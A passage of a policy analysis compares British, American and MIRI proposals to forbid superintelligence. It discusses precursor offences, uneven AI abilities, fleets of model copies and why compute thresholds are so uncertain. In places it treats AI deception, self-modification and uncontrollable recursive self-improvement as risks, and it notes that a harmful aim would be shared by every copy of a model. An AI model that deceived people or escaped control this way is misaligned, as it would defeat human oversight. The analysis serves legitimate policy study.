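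Precursor accelerants are research aims that would make superintelligence much more likely. The bill names one, automated AI research, in which AI systems choose the hypotheses, design the experiments or train new models with "material autonomy". Intentionally pursuing it would be an offence in itself. A system does not have material autonomy if a person approved its aims and methods before each important stage. Nominal human involvement does not count under the section on skills, but the section on accelerants has no such exclusion, so a company might comply by having someone approve each stage without reviewing it.

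### The recklessness offence

The bill makes it a crime to develop superintelligence intentionally, or to act "with reckless disregard" for the risk of developing it. A person acts recklessly if there is a substantial risk that their activity could develop superintelligence or help to do so, and they ignore that risk or go ahead when a reasonable person with the same knowledge and resources would stop.

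Both parts would be hard to prove if the prosecutor had to show how close a model was to superintelligence, so the bill makes them easier to establish. It presumes a substantial risk whenever someone's work has led to a material improvement in a precursor skill. An improvement is material if an expert in evaluating AI would consider it a meaningful increase. Recklessness is then established if the person broke the rules on precautions and the breach is connected to the risk, unless there is evidence to the contrary. A jury could therefore convict without proof that the system was, or would have become, superintelligent.

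The intentional offence also covers work designed to improve a precursor skill, which counts as work designed to facilitate superintelligence. Good intentions are no defence. A security company could commit the offence by training a model to break into its clients' networks to find their weaknesses. The maker of an agent that runs an online business and spends the proceeds on more computing might also commit it.

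An individual would face up to life in prison. A company would face a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and the court would normally have to order that the model, its training data and the hardware be destroyed. Individuals would have a defence if they did not intend to take part, could not reasonably have known and took all reasonable steps to avoid taking part.

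These rules are severe, but they have some limits. Before issuing the precautions, the Home Secretary would have to give Parliament evidence that they go no further than the threat requires. The Home Secretary would also have to review that assessment at least every six months. The burden on each developer must be proportionate to the risk.

### Precursor traits in the American bill

The US bill restricts systems rather than the work of improving them. According to *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article in the libertarian magazine Reason, the bill defines a precursor characteristic as any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six, including the capacity to deceive humans, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to modify the system's own functions. No one may develop, possess, fund or deploy a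 system that displays even one of these traits, including for internal use at a company.

Another capability on the list is to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Reason points out that the sponsors' press release said today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get round restrictions to hack into computers, which is also on the list. By the sponsors' account, the bill would therefore outlaw models that companies already sell. A press release does not bind a court, and a judge might decide that automating research means automating all of it. It would be harder to argue that today's models do not "greatly accelerate" research. Reason cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company was using AI in its research.

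The precursor traits also undo much of the change from "match" to "exceeds". A system that matched a capable human across most tasks could surely deceive people, since humans can, and could probably do useful AI research. The list of precursors would therefore prohibit it, even though the definition of superintelligence would not.

The penalties apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. The maximum is 20 years in prison, which Sanders and Casar's summary compared with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The summary also listed a "corporate death penalty" for companies. Fortune reported that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, although some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that wants an enforceable deal with China, praised the sponsors but called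 for "a more measured approach".

In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" to ban recursive self-improvement, the feedback loop in which AI builds better AI. He thought the bill might attract Republicans. When asked how the ban would work, he pointed to the existing bill, which according to Reason uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" only once and doesn't define it.

### MIRI's presumption

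Article II of Scher and colleagues' agreement treats AI development as aimed at superintelligence if it breaks the agreement's limits on training and the authorities have not approved it. An inspector adds up the operations, compares the total with the limit and checks for a permit. The inspector does not have to establish what the finished model could do or what the developer intended.

This is the only one of the three texts that uses training compute to decide whether somebody is trying to build superintelligence. The definition states the agreement's purpose, and the compute limit is the rule applied in practice. This approach is much easier to enforce than the British or American one, and two rival governments could check each other's compute calculations. However, the presumption is sometimes false. If a company trained a large weather-forecasting model that could not plan anything,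 and exceeded the limit without permission, the agreement would still treat the run as an attempt at superintelligence.

How narrowly a presumption of this kind applies depends on where the compute limit is set. A limit just below the compute needed for superintelligence would cover little else. As a precaution, MIRI sets its limit below the compute used to train many models already in use.

### Whether these laws forbid only superintelligence

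None of the three proposals would stop all AI, but they differ in what they would still allow. The MIRI agreement would let people keep using today's models but would stop larger training runs and some research. The UK bill would also leave most existing systems in use, because its precursor offences cover improving a skill rather than already having it. In an emergency, however, the Home Secretary could order a company to restrict a system for renewable periods of up to six months if a precursor skill was approaching a dangerous level, even if the company had broken no rule. The US bill would affect existing systems the most because it covers possession. Casar told reporters that it would not pause all AI and spoke warmly of medical breakthroughs, but that is hard to reconcile with a ban on possessing any system that can deceive humans.

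The UK bill would matter most in the future. A developer can't easily make a general model better at programming without making it better at breaking into computers, and the bill accounts for this by requiring developers to manage abilities that carry over into the precursor skills. Almost any substantial improvement to a general model could therefore put its developer at risk of committing the recklessness offence. Google DeepMind, which is based in London, would have to worry about this even if it trained its models abroad, because the bill applies whenever a substantial part of the technical or organisational work takes place in Britain.

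Starting with wide rules is defensible, because legislators who don't know where the boundary is can narrow them as scientists learn more. ControlAI's bill also openly lists the restriction of precursors as a separate purpose in its first section. But restricting precursors is a different proposal from the one in the *Statement on Superintelligence*, and someone who signed the Statement has not necessarily agreed to it.

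An international agreement would also face a problem with the word "superintelligence". The UK bill defines it by the danger to British institutions, so other states could not simply copy the definition. The US government now uses the term for AI in general. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that he would call AI "superintelligence" because "artificial" makes it sound fake, Roll Call reported. An executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" for AI, although Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the order left the legal definition of AI unchanged. Sanders has urged Trump to work with Xi Jinping on a ban on superintelligence, which in the administration's vocabulary would mean a ban on all AI.

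## Whether human-level AI can be allowed and superintelligence forbidden

A law that permits human-level AI but forbids superintelligence needs a gap between the two that is wide enough for a regulator to set a limit within it and for developers to stop before crossing that limit. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of firms that employ people and machines, distinguishes the two by giving every worker a score for each skill. An AI whose scores are within the human range is a minimal form of human-level AI, and an AI whose scores are above that whole range is superintelligent.

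If there were only one skill, every AI at or above human level would be either human-level or superintelligent, but with two skills an AI can be neither. Suppose people score between 2 and 8 out of 10 at both mathematics and practical judgement, and an AI scores 10 at mathematics and 4 at judgement. It is better at mathematics than any human, so it lies outside the human range, but many people have better judgement, so it isn't superintelligent either. The best AI systems of 2026 look a lot like this.

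### Uneven ability

Researchers call this kind of unevenness "jagged". *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) cites a 2023 field experiment with management consultants, in which AI greatly improved their work on some tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. AI has since improved a great deal at the tasks it does best, and in mathematics its best results now surpass anything human specialists had achieved.

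On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 AI-generated results on open problems, out of about 4,000 problems it had tried. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the results solve the whole problem and another 27% solve special cases. One is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving the problem exactly. The proof comes with a computer-checked version. Some specialists had doubted that the conjecture was true. *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) describes how three others hurried to publish a milestone of their own when they heard rumours that an AI proof was coming.

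Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for much of her career, read the paper that night. Her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quotes her in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) as saying that the proof introduces a completely new and bizarre code, unlike the ones specialists had been using. She also found the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help", with citations that were often irrelevant. So the system found a proof that no human specialist had found, but explained it less well than a careful graduate student would have.

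The gaps are wider outside mathematics. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics, but 72.6% on a test of ordinary computer use. It could work alone for about 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but for only 70 minutes at an 80% success rate, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese commentary. The same article describes an AI that ran a small shop in San Francisco by itself, fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave too readily and lost $62,000 in four months.

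These examples come from several systems, and it would be wrong to add their strengths together. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) makes this point about another OpenAI proof, which came from an internal model stronger than Astra. Still, each system is uneven by itself, which makes it hard to identify a "human-level" stage. Suppose a capable human would score 100 on each of ten skills, and an AI's scores run from 60 to 150 in steps of ten. If all ten scores rise at the same rate, the strongest will be at 190 when the weakest reaches 100, and nine of the ten will be above human level. There is never a stage at which this AI is about as good as a person at all ten skills.

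Uneven abilities make a narrow ban somewhat more workable. An AI with one serious weakness, such as an inability to remember what it did last week, might stay legal and controllable for years even if it were superhuman at mathematics. But a system can be dangerous because of its strongest abilities alone. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) lists kinds of AI that could arrive before human-level AI, including one that can design a pandemic virus and one that can run sophisticated cyberattacks on power grids. A ban on superintelligence would leave both legal.

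### Many copies of one model

Now suppose that a company does have a model that is human-level and no better, and that it runs 10,000 copies, each ten times as fast as a person. A copy can work all 168 hours of the week, against an employee's 40, so each one does the work of

10 × 168 ÷ 40 = 42 employees,

and the 10,000 copies do the work of 420,000. The number of copies isn't fanciful, because Leech and colleagues mention that OpenAI had used swarms of 10,000 agents on earlier mathematical problems.

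The computing power might not be hard to find either. Aguirre estimates that producing text at the speed of human thought takes 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. At the lower figure, the whole fleet would need 10^20 FLOP/s, about a seventh of the rated capacity of Amazon's site in New Carlisle. At the higher figure, it would need almost one and a half such sites. Models that reason at length need much more. Aguirre calculates that OpenAI's o3 needed around 10^20 FLOP/s to keep up with a person on one set of puzzles. Chips supplying that much computing power might therefore support 100,000 human-speed workers or only one, depending on how much reasoning the model has to do.

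It is also unclear how well the copies would work together. *Organizing Intelligence* calls an AI "supercooperative" if output per machine in an all-AI firm grows without limit as the firm gets larger, but a human-level AI need not be supercooperative. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so 10,000 of them may check each other's work less well than ten people with different training. Faster thinking also wouldn't speed up some work. If 40% of a drug project's time is spent waiting for cells to grow and patients to respond, even infinitely fast thinking would make the project only 2.5 times as fast.

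These limits reduce the 420,000, but they would have to reduce it enormously before the fleet was no better than a human team. Whether the fleet is a superintelligence depends on the definition. *From AGI to ASI* (Leibo, Dafoe and colleagues, 2026) describes superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of humans. The fleet could meet that description even though no single copy is smarter than a good employee, so a court that tested one copy at a time would find nothing illegal.

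Governments' control over organisations of 420,000 people, which no individual could outperform, does not show that they could control a fleet of copies of a human-level model. People in organisations quarrel, resign, talk to journalists and sometimes refuse orders, but if one copy of a model has a harmful aim that its developer missed, all the others probably have it too. Permission to build one human-level model therefore amounts to permission to build the fleet, unless a separate rule limits the model's use.

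### Running an unchanged model for longer

A developer can also improve results without more copies of the finished product or any further training, by spending more computation on each answer. The simplest method is to try many times. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the attempts are independent, and a program can recognise a correct solution, then the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

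1 − (1 − p)^n.

A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt would have a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 500 independent attempts. Real attempts aren't fully independent, so the gain is smaller. Repeated attempts also require a reliable way to identify a correct answer. Proof-checking software can do this in mathematics, which helps explain why AI has gone so far ahead there, but no program can confirm that a shop manager made the right decision about a lease.

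The software around a model can matter as much as the number of attempts. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments whose rules the player has to work out, Astra scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard software. With the same parameters, but with software that kept its earlier reasoning available from one step to the next, it scored 99.9%. AGI Society also reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the typical human tester on 96% of the levels. An evaluator who used only the standard software would have rated Astra a moderate performer and approved it.

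*LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) lists earlier findings that longer reasoning can lower accuracy and that models' performance can collapse once problems pass a certain complexity. So even a large amount of inference may not turn a given human-level model into a superintelligence. Regulators still face a smaller problem, because a model's ability depends on the computation and tools it is given, and its owner can change both after the regulator has approved the model.

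### No natural break

There is no particular reason to expect AI ability to stay flat at human level for a while and then jump, though none of this would matter much if it did. Leibo and colleagues, several of whom work at Google DeepMind, treat machine intelligence as a continuum and suggest that society may go through a series of large changes instead of a single one. Aguirre likewise describes his categories as points along continuous spectra.

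The terms "AGI" and "superintelligence" overlap. Aguirre defines "full" AGI as the ability to perform essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, and notes that no human has this ability. This is close to what the *Statement on Superintelligence* would forbid. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, a consultancy's comment on the September claims about Astra, objects that several of the tests critics propose for AGI look more like tests of superintelligence.

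The speed of the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence affects whether regulators could use the gap between them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adopts Bostrom's scale, which runs from a slow transition over decades or centuries to a fast one over minutes or days. In a slow transition, regulators would have time to act, but each system would be only slightly better than the last, with no obvious place to stop. A fast transition would leave a clear difference between the last human-level system and the first superintelligence, but nobody would have time to pass a law after one appeared and before the other did.

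### Scoring human-level AI

Companies have trouble defining terms like AGI even when a lot of money depends on them. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft once contained a clause that would take effect when AGI was achieved. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the two companies reportedly considered defining AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit, which measures commercial success rather than ability. Huxiu reports that they have since replaced the trigger with a fixed date. In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought AGI had arrived, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, agreed, but neither offered a test for it.

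Hendrycks and colleagues proposed defining AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from a century of human ability tests, to divide intelligence into ten components worth 10% each. Evaluators give the AI tasks adapted from those tests and add up its scores, and a total of 100% counts as AGI.

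| Component | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving knowledge accurately | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing and speech | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

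In August 2026 the project's website, run by Hendrycks and colleagues, still gave scores for only these two models. Astra would surely score higher than GPT-5, especially for reasoning about new problems. It probably wouldn't reach 100%, because according to Huxiu it can't carry the useful notations it invents during one task over to the next. If it still scored zero for storing memories, its maximum would be 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system that scored 90% but couldn't store memories would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the score for each ability along with the total.

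A worse problem with using the score as a legal limit is that it stops at human level. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics in 2025, so a model that could prove the Unique Games Conjecture would score no higher. A law that set the limit at 100% would ban human-level AI, yet allow a system that was far beyond humans at nine components but had a poor memory. Hendrycks and colleagues define superintelligence separately but give no score for it.

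*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition also omits how independently a system can act. A model that answers questions brilliantly could be rated the same as one that pursues its own plans for a month.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Independence is central to Aguirre's approach. He argues that the worst risks come from systems that combine three properties, and that regulators should be much stricter with the combination than with any one of them.

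A system has strong autonomy if it can carry out long or complex real-world tasks that matter without significant human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. Self-driving cars meet this standard, but GPT-4 doesn't. A system has strong generality if it can handle many tasks it wasn't specifically trained for and learn new ones, as GPT-4 can and AlphaFold can't. A system has strong intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best and, if it is a general system, across a broad range of tasks. AlphaFold and o3 meet this standard, but GPT-4 doesn't.

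Under his proposal, a developer could freely train a system with one strong property but would have to register a system with two. For a system with all three, the authorities would have to approve a safety plan before training, and the developer would later have to guarantee that the risk of major harm stayed within authorised limits. Developers of such systems would also be liable for any harm, even if they had not been careless.

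The scheme worked well for the models of early 2025, when Aguirre published it, because the leading ones were general and often expert but couldn't do much alone. Astra, a late-2026 model, is plainly general and at least as capable as o3, and Huxiu describes it working alone for days on jobs that span several occupations. It meets all three of Aguirre's criteria, so its successors would need approval before training, though AlphaFold still wouldn't.

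Developers could try to stay out of the strictest class by making a general scientific adviser that never acts. The forum post *What could a policy banning AGI look like?* describes how a company might use this defence, saying its system is good only at thinking and bad at acting. Aguirre counts a system as autonomous if others could easily make it so, and he admits that it may be hard to build a very capable general system that nobody could easily convert.

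However, the three properties don't separate human-level AI from superintelligence. The bar for intelligence is expert level, so a system a thousand times better than any expert would get the same classification as one that only matches experts. Aguirre instead relies on compute limits to forbid superintelligence. His highest tier prohibits any model that uses more than 10^27 FLOP for training or runs at more than 10^20 FLOP/s, until states agree to raise the caps. He calls compute a proxy for capability, and capability a proxy for risk.

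### Lines on a continuum

Supporters of a narrow ban can accept that there is no natural break between human-level AI and superintelligence, because laws often set limits where no natural break exists. Drivers' reflexes don't suddenly fail at the legal alcohol limit, and people don't suddenly mature at eighteen. The comments on *The problem with defining an AGI ban by outcome*, another forum post, mention the international limits on missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. That limit is useful even though a missile that flies 290 kilometres is almost as dangerous.

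This is a good reply to the claim that a blurred boundary makes a ban impossible. But the examples have two advantages that a ban on superintelligence would lack. Officials can measure blood alcohol, age and range directly, and going slightly over the limit rarely causes an irreversible disaster. A driver just over the alcohol limit usually gets home, and if the police stop the car, a court can deal with the offence afterwards. If a superintelligence would be beyond human control, a developer who overshot the line might be unable to correct the mistake.

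Even a measurable limit can fail. One participant in the same discussion describes the former American ban on assault weapons, which identified them largely by features that made them look military. More powerful hunting rifles stayed legal, and the participant thinks the ban largely failed to reduce gun violence. A limit on a model's size, or on the hardware it runs on, could fail in the same way if it had little to do with what the model can do.

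The other reply, from a second participant, is to set the limit well below the dangerous level and move it later. A developer who overshot the limit slightly would then still be safe, and defining superintelligence precisely would be less urgent.

A safety margin can also forbid useful systems that are not superintelligent. Suppose that a capable human scores 100 on some scale, that experts think superintelligence begins somewhere between 130 and 300, and that tests can underestimate a system by 20 points. A regulator who wants to be sure of preventing superintelligence must stop developers at a measured score of 110. If superintelligence really begins at 300, the law also forbids everything between 110 and 300, including systems that might have been very good at medicine and no threat to anyone. If the regulator counts fleets as well as single models, 110 is too high and the margin must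 cover human-level AI too, because thousands of fast copies of a model that scores 100 may already do more than any human organisation.

A law like that could be wise, but it would also forbid a large and uncertain range of AI below superintelligence.

Limiting how developers run their models could recover part of that range. A state could permit a human-level model but restrict its speed and the number of connected copies, which is roughly what Aguirre's cap of 10^20 FLOP/s is for. By his estimates, however, the cap would allow anything from a single human-speed copy of a model that reasons at length to 100,000 copies of a model that needs less compute. Inspectors would also have to monitor the everyday use of legal models as well as the training of new ones. Aguirre wants to hold back full AGI as well as superintelligence, and to keep the general ability of AI at approximately human level.

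## Why no one can say how much training compute superintelligence needs

To stop only superintelligence, a compute limit would have to be just below the amount of training compute that produces it. Researchers have estimated the compute needed to train human-level AI or "transformative" AI, which would change the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did. Those estimates differ by a factor of more than a trillion, and most of them are for AI less capable than superintelligence.

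### Comparing training with biology

The best-known early attempt at an estimate is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), by Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. She tried to estimate how much compute developers would need to train transformative AI with 2020 methods. She had no direct evidence, so she compared AI training with the processes that produced human intelligence, using several biological quantities as starting points, or anchors, and adjusting from there.

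Her lowest anchor was a human lifetime. If a brain performs about 10^15 FLOP/s and a person takes about 10^9 seconds (32 years) to reach peak productivity, the total is

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 s = 10^24 FLOP.

Cotra multiplied this by 1,000, a factor she called somewhat arbitrary, to account for AI needing far more experience than a person. OpenAI had trained its language model GPT-3 on as much text as a person could read in about 100 lifetimes. Children may also be born with useful knowledge from evolution.

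The highest anchor was the total computation performed by animal nervous systems over the course of evolution. Animals have had neurons for roughly 10^16 seconds. Cotra assumed that about 10^21 ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one was about as simple as a nematode worm, whose nervous system performs perhaps 10^4 FLOP/s. Together they performed 10^25 FLOP/s, or 10^41 FLOP over the whole period.

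For her middle estimates, Cotra imagined a neural network that does about 10^16 FLOP per second, somewhat more than a brain. She estimated that it would need around 10^15 training examples. The compute also depends on how long each example lasts. A model learning to predict the next word can be scored at once, but a model learning to run a research project might not be scored for months. If each example lasts one second, training takes 10^31 FLOP, and if each lasts four months, it takes 10^38. Cotra thought that anything from a second to several years was plausible, and called this her biggest source of uncertainty.

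She gave these brain-sized networks a combined probability of 65%, the lifetime anchor 5%, the evolution anchor 10%, and an anchor based on the size of the human genome 10%. The last 10% was for the possibility that even evolution's total compute would not be enough. She made clear that these weights were her own judgement. Nobody can check them against weaker systems, because the anchors make no predictions about AI below the transformative level. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) made this objection in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* and noted that the combined estimate covers more than 20 orders of magnitude.

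Cotra's approach has still aged better than many critics expected. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander concludes that her main mistake was assuming that better methods would make training about 30% more efficient each year, when the real figure was closer to 200%. Tom Davidson's later model, which builds on hers, originally predicted human-level AI in 2043 but predicts 2030 with corrected inputs.

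That is good evidence that the method works for forecasting dates, but not that its compute estimate is right. Alexander's figures imply that effective compute (compute adjusted for better methods) grows 10.7-fold a year. At that pace, an estimate of the compute required could be 1,000 times too high and the predicted date would be only about three years late. That error is tolerable in a forecast, but a treaty limit set 1,000 times too high would be practically useless.

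### Extrapolating from scaling laws

Barnett and Besiroglu, who worked at Epoch AI, wanted to replace biology with measurements of real models. They started from a scaling law, an equation that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. It predicts the pretraining loss, L, from the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow.

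The equation doesn't indicate how low the loss must be for a model to do a scientist's job. Barnett and Besiroglu imagined an expert judge who reads a text and tries to tell whether a model or a human expert wrote it. As the loss approaches E, the judge needs to read more tokens to be sure. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that if the judge could read a whole scientific paper without being able to tell, the model is at least as competent as the scientist. So they choose a length of text, calculate the loss at which a model could pass as a human expert over that length, and calculate the compute needed to reach that loss.

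Two of the inputs come from polls of Epoch AI's own staff. One is the length of text, with an 80% range of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. The other is how many times as many tokens a human judge needs as a perfect one, with a median of 53. The scaling law greatly magnifies any error in these guesses. With Epoch AI's values for α and β (0.34 and 0.28), a model needs about 3 million times as much compute to pass for ten times as long. The range for text length alone therefore translates into about 13 orders of magnitude of compute. The second guess adds more uncertainty, as does the question of whether the scaling law still holds so far beyond the training runs it came from.

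The method also gives a ceiling rather than a central estimate, because a system can be competent without resembling a human. A Go program, for example, may play brilliantly using moves no person would make. Epoch AI allowed for this by moving its estimates closer to 10^25 FLOP, keeping five-sevenths of the distance on a logarithmic scale. This adjustment rests on judgement alone, and it lowers an estimate of 10^32 FLOP to 10^30, a hundredfold reduction. The resulting forecast has a median date of 2029 for transformative AI and a 10% chance that it comes after 2084 or never. Epoch AI warns that the forecast is an extrapolation and not its researchers' overall view.

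### Loss and ability

Even a perfect scaling law would predict only the loss, and no agreed formula converts loss into general ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, makes the best case for using loss anyway. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that most other AI techniques merely harness the intelligence that pretraining creates, and proposes that companies compare their models by perplexity, the exponential of the loss.

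He also released some of OpenAI's figures, which overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. These losses correspond to perplexities of 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1, which means that GPT-3.5, for example, was as unsure of the next token as someone choosing among 2.7 equally likely options. An observer in 2023 could not have told from the step from 2.5 to 2.1 that AI would start solving famous open problems there, and OpenAI itself matched the number to the ability after it had the model.

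Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, and he may well be right. But "transformative capabilities" could mean anything from much better drug design to superintelligence, and a regulator would need to know which to expect.

One reason for the gap is that loss is an average over every token, and most tokens are easy. Suppose that one token in 1,000 contains the difficult step of an argument, and a better model cuts the loss on those tokens from 5 to 1. The average falls by only 0.004, even though the better model can complete arguments that the earlier one could not. Loss also depends on the text used for testing. OpenAI measures loss on its own code, so the results may not apply to medicine or diplomacy. Two models with the same loss can also differ widely in ability after post-training, as GPT-4o and o1 did.

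Loss is probably still a better guide than compute, and Anthropic's Jared Kaplan thinks so too. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who prefers loss because much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently, which a compute limit would not account for.

### What forecasters do now

By 2025, AI could do enough useful work for forecasters to extrapolate its performance directly instead of comparing it with brains. The AI Futures Project, which had earlier written the scenario "AI 2027", based its *AI Futures Model* (2025) on METR's "time horizon". This is the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a human expert. The model extended the trend in time horizons to the point where AI could replace a leading company's entire coding staff, and calculated how much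 effective compute that would take.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project acknowledged that no one knew which time horizon corresponds to AI replacing the coding staff, or even whether any finite one does. It added two other measures, the revenue of leading AI companies and how much AI speeds up their programmers. All three gave similar dates, which is some reason to trust them. But the forecasters still had to guess what value of each measure would mean that AI could replace the programmers. One forecaster assumed it could do so once it made coding about 20 times faster. A compute limit also treats training compute as a single number that determines capability, an approach the group said "seems increasingly fraught".

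Less than three months later, the forecasters revised their dates, mainly because of METR's estimate of how much Anthropic's progress had accelerated. From that estimate, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of the forecasters' August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development.

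Similarly, Cotra, who now works at METR, published predictions for the year in January 2026. By March she had written in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that her software engineering predictions already looked much too conservative.

### From human level to superintelligence

Biology offers no reference point for estimating how much compute superintelligence needs, because neither a human lifetime nor the whole of evolution has produced a superintelligence. Barnett and Besiroglu's method does not provide a reference point either. If a model's papers are indistinguishable from a scientist's, they show that the model is as good as the scientist, but not that it is far better, however long they are. The method's upper bound on the compute needed for human-level AI is therefore not an upper bound for superintelligence.

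The AI Futures Project does model the further step. It defines superintelligence as AI that, at virtually all cognitive tasks, is ahead of the best humans by twice as much as they are ahead of the median professional. If the median professional scores 50 at some task and the best human scores 80, a superintelligence would have to score 140. This definition is more precise than those in the bills and draft treaties, but nobody has a scale on which to measure it across all tasks. The forecasters also say their conversion from research skill to general ability is very rough.

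In some of their simulations, AI that can do all AI research becomes superintelligent within months because it keeps finding better methods. In others, the improvements run out and superintelligence needs more compute. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, put the chance of getting from automated coding to superintelligence at 30% within a year and 60% within three years. So the extra training compute needed could be close to nothing or enormous, and there are no past cases to learn from.

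### What uncertainty does to the limit

A calculation with assumed numbers shows why this matters. Let X be the base-10 logarithm of the training compute that superintelligence needs, so X = 28 means 10^28 FLOP. Suppose X follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 28 and standard deviation 2. The best guess is then 10^28 FLOP, with about a two-thirds chance that the true figure is between 10^26 and 10^30 FLOP.

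A limit of 10^27 FLOP might look cautious, since it is a tenth of the best guess. But it is only half a standard deviation below the mean, so

P(X < 27) = Φ((27 − 28) / 2) = Φ(−0.5) ≈ 0.31,

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a point. There would be a 31% chance that a developer could build superintelligence without breaking the limit. To reduce this to 5%, the limit has to be 1.645 standard deviations below the mean:

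28 − 1.645 × 2 ≈ 24.7.

That is about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, a quarter of the compute used to train GPT-4 and 1/2,000 of the best guess. The table shows the results under other assumptions.

| Best guess (FLOP) | Standard deviation of X | Chance that 10^27 is too high | Limit for a 5% chance (FLOP) | Limit for a 1% chance (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^28 | 1 | 16% | 2 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 |
| 10^28 | 2 | 31% | 5 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^23 |
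| 10^28 | 3 | 37% | 10^23 | 10^21 |
| 10^30 | 2 | 7% | 5 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^25 |
| 10^30 | 3 | 16% | 10^25 | 10^23 |
| 10^32 | 3 | 5% | 10^27 | 10^25 |

In the first three rows the best guess stays the same, but the limit for a 5% chance falls by a factor of about 44 each time the standard deviation rises by one. Because of this, someone who is fairly sure of a best guess of 10^28 can allow larger training runs than someone who is very unsure of a best guess of 10^30.

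Superintelligence may need more training compute than human-level AI, but this possibility raises the limit less than it raises the best guess. Suppose that the original distribution, with a mean of 28 and a standard deviation of 2, describes human-level AI, and that superintelligence is equally likely to need no extra training compute or 100 times as much. The best guess then rises tenfold. The limit for a 5% chance of superintelligence rises only fourfold, to 2 × 10^25 FLOP, because it depends mainly on the cases in which superintelligence needs little compute.

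These percentages are the chances that superintelligence is possible below the limit. To build it, somebody would still have to find the right method. A limit of 10^27 also has a 69% chance of being low enough, so a government that could not get a stricter treaty might reasonably accept it. But that leaves a 31% chance that the limit is too high, which few people who think superintelligence could cause human extinction would call safe. Scher and colleagues write that "nobody knows what scale of training would reach particularly dangerous AI capability levels". They argue for a conservative limit because one that is too high could lead to immense damage.

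### Whether larger training runs will settle it

One objection to the calculation is that companies have trained many models with more than 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and none of them is a superintelligence. The low end of the distribution is therefore already wrong, and each larger run will correct it further.

This objection is strong. If Grok 4's training, which took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, rules out every value of X up to 26.7, the chance that superintelligence is possible below 10^27 FLOP falls from 31% to 7%, and the limit for a 5% chance rises to about 8 × 10^26 FLOP. Cotra reasoned similarly in 2020. She gave no probability to amounts below 10^23 FLOP, roughly the largest training run at the time, and reduced the probability of amounts up to 10^27 FLOP, because a company would probably have built transformative AI already if it took so little compute.

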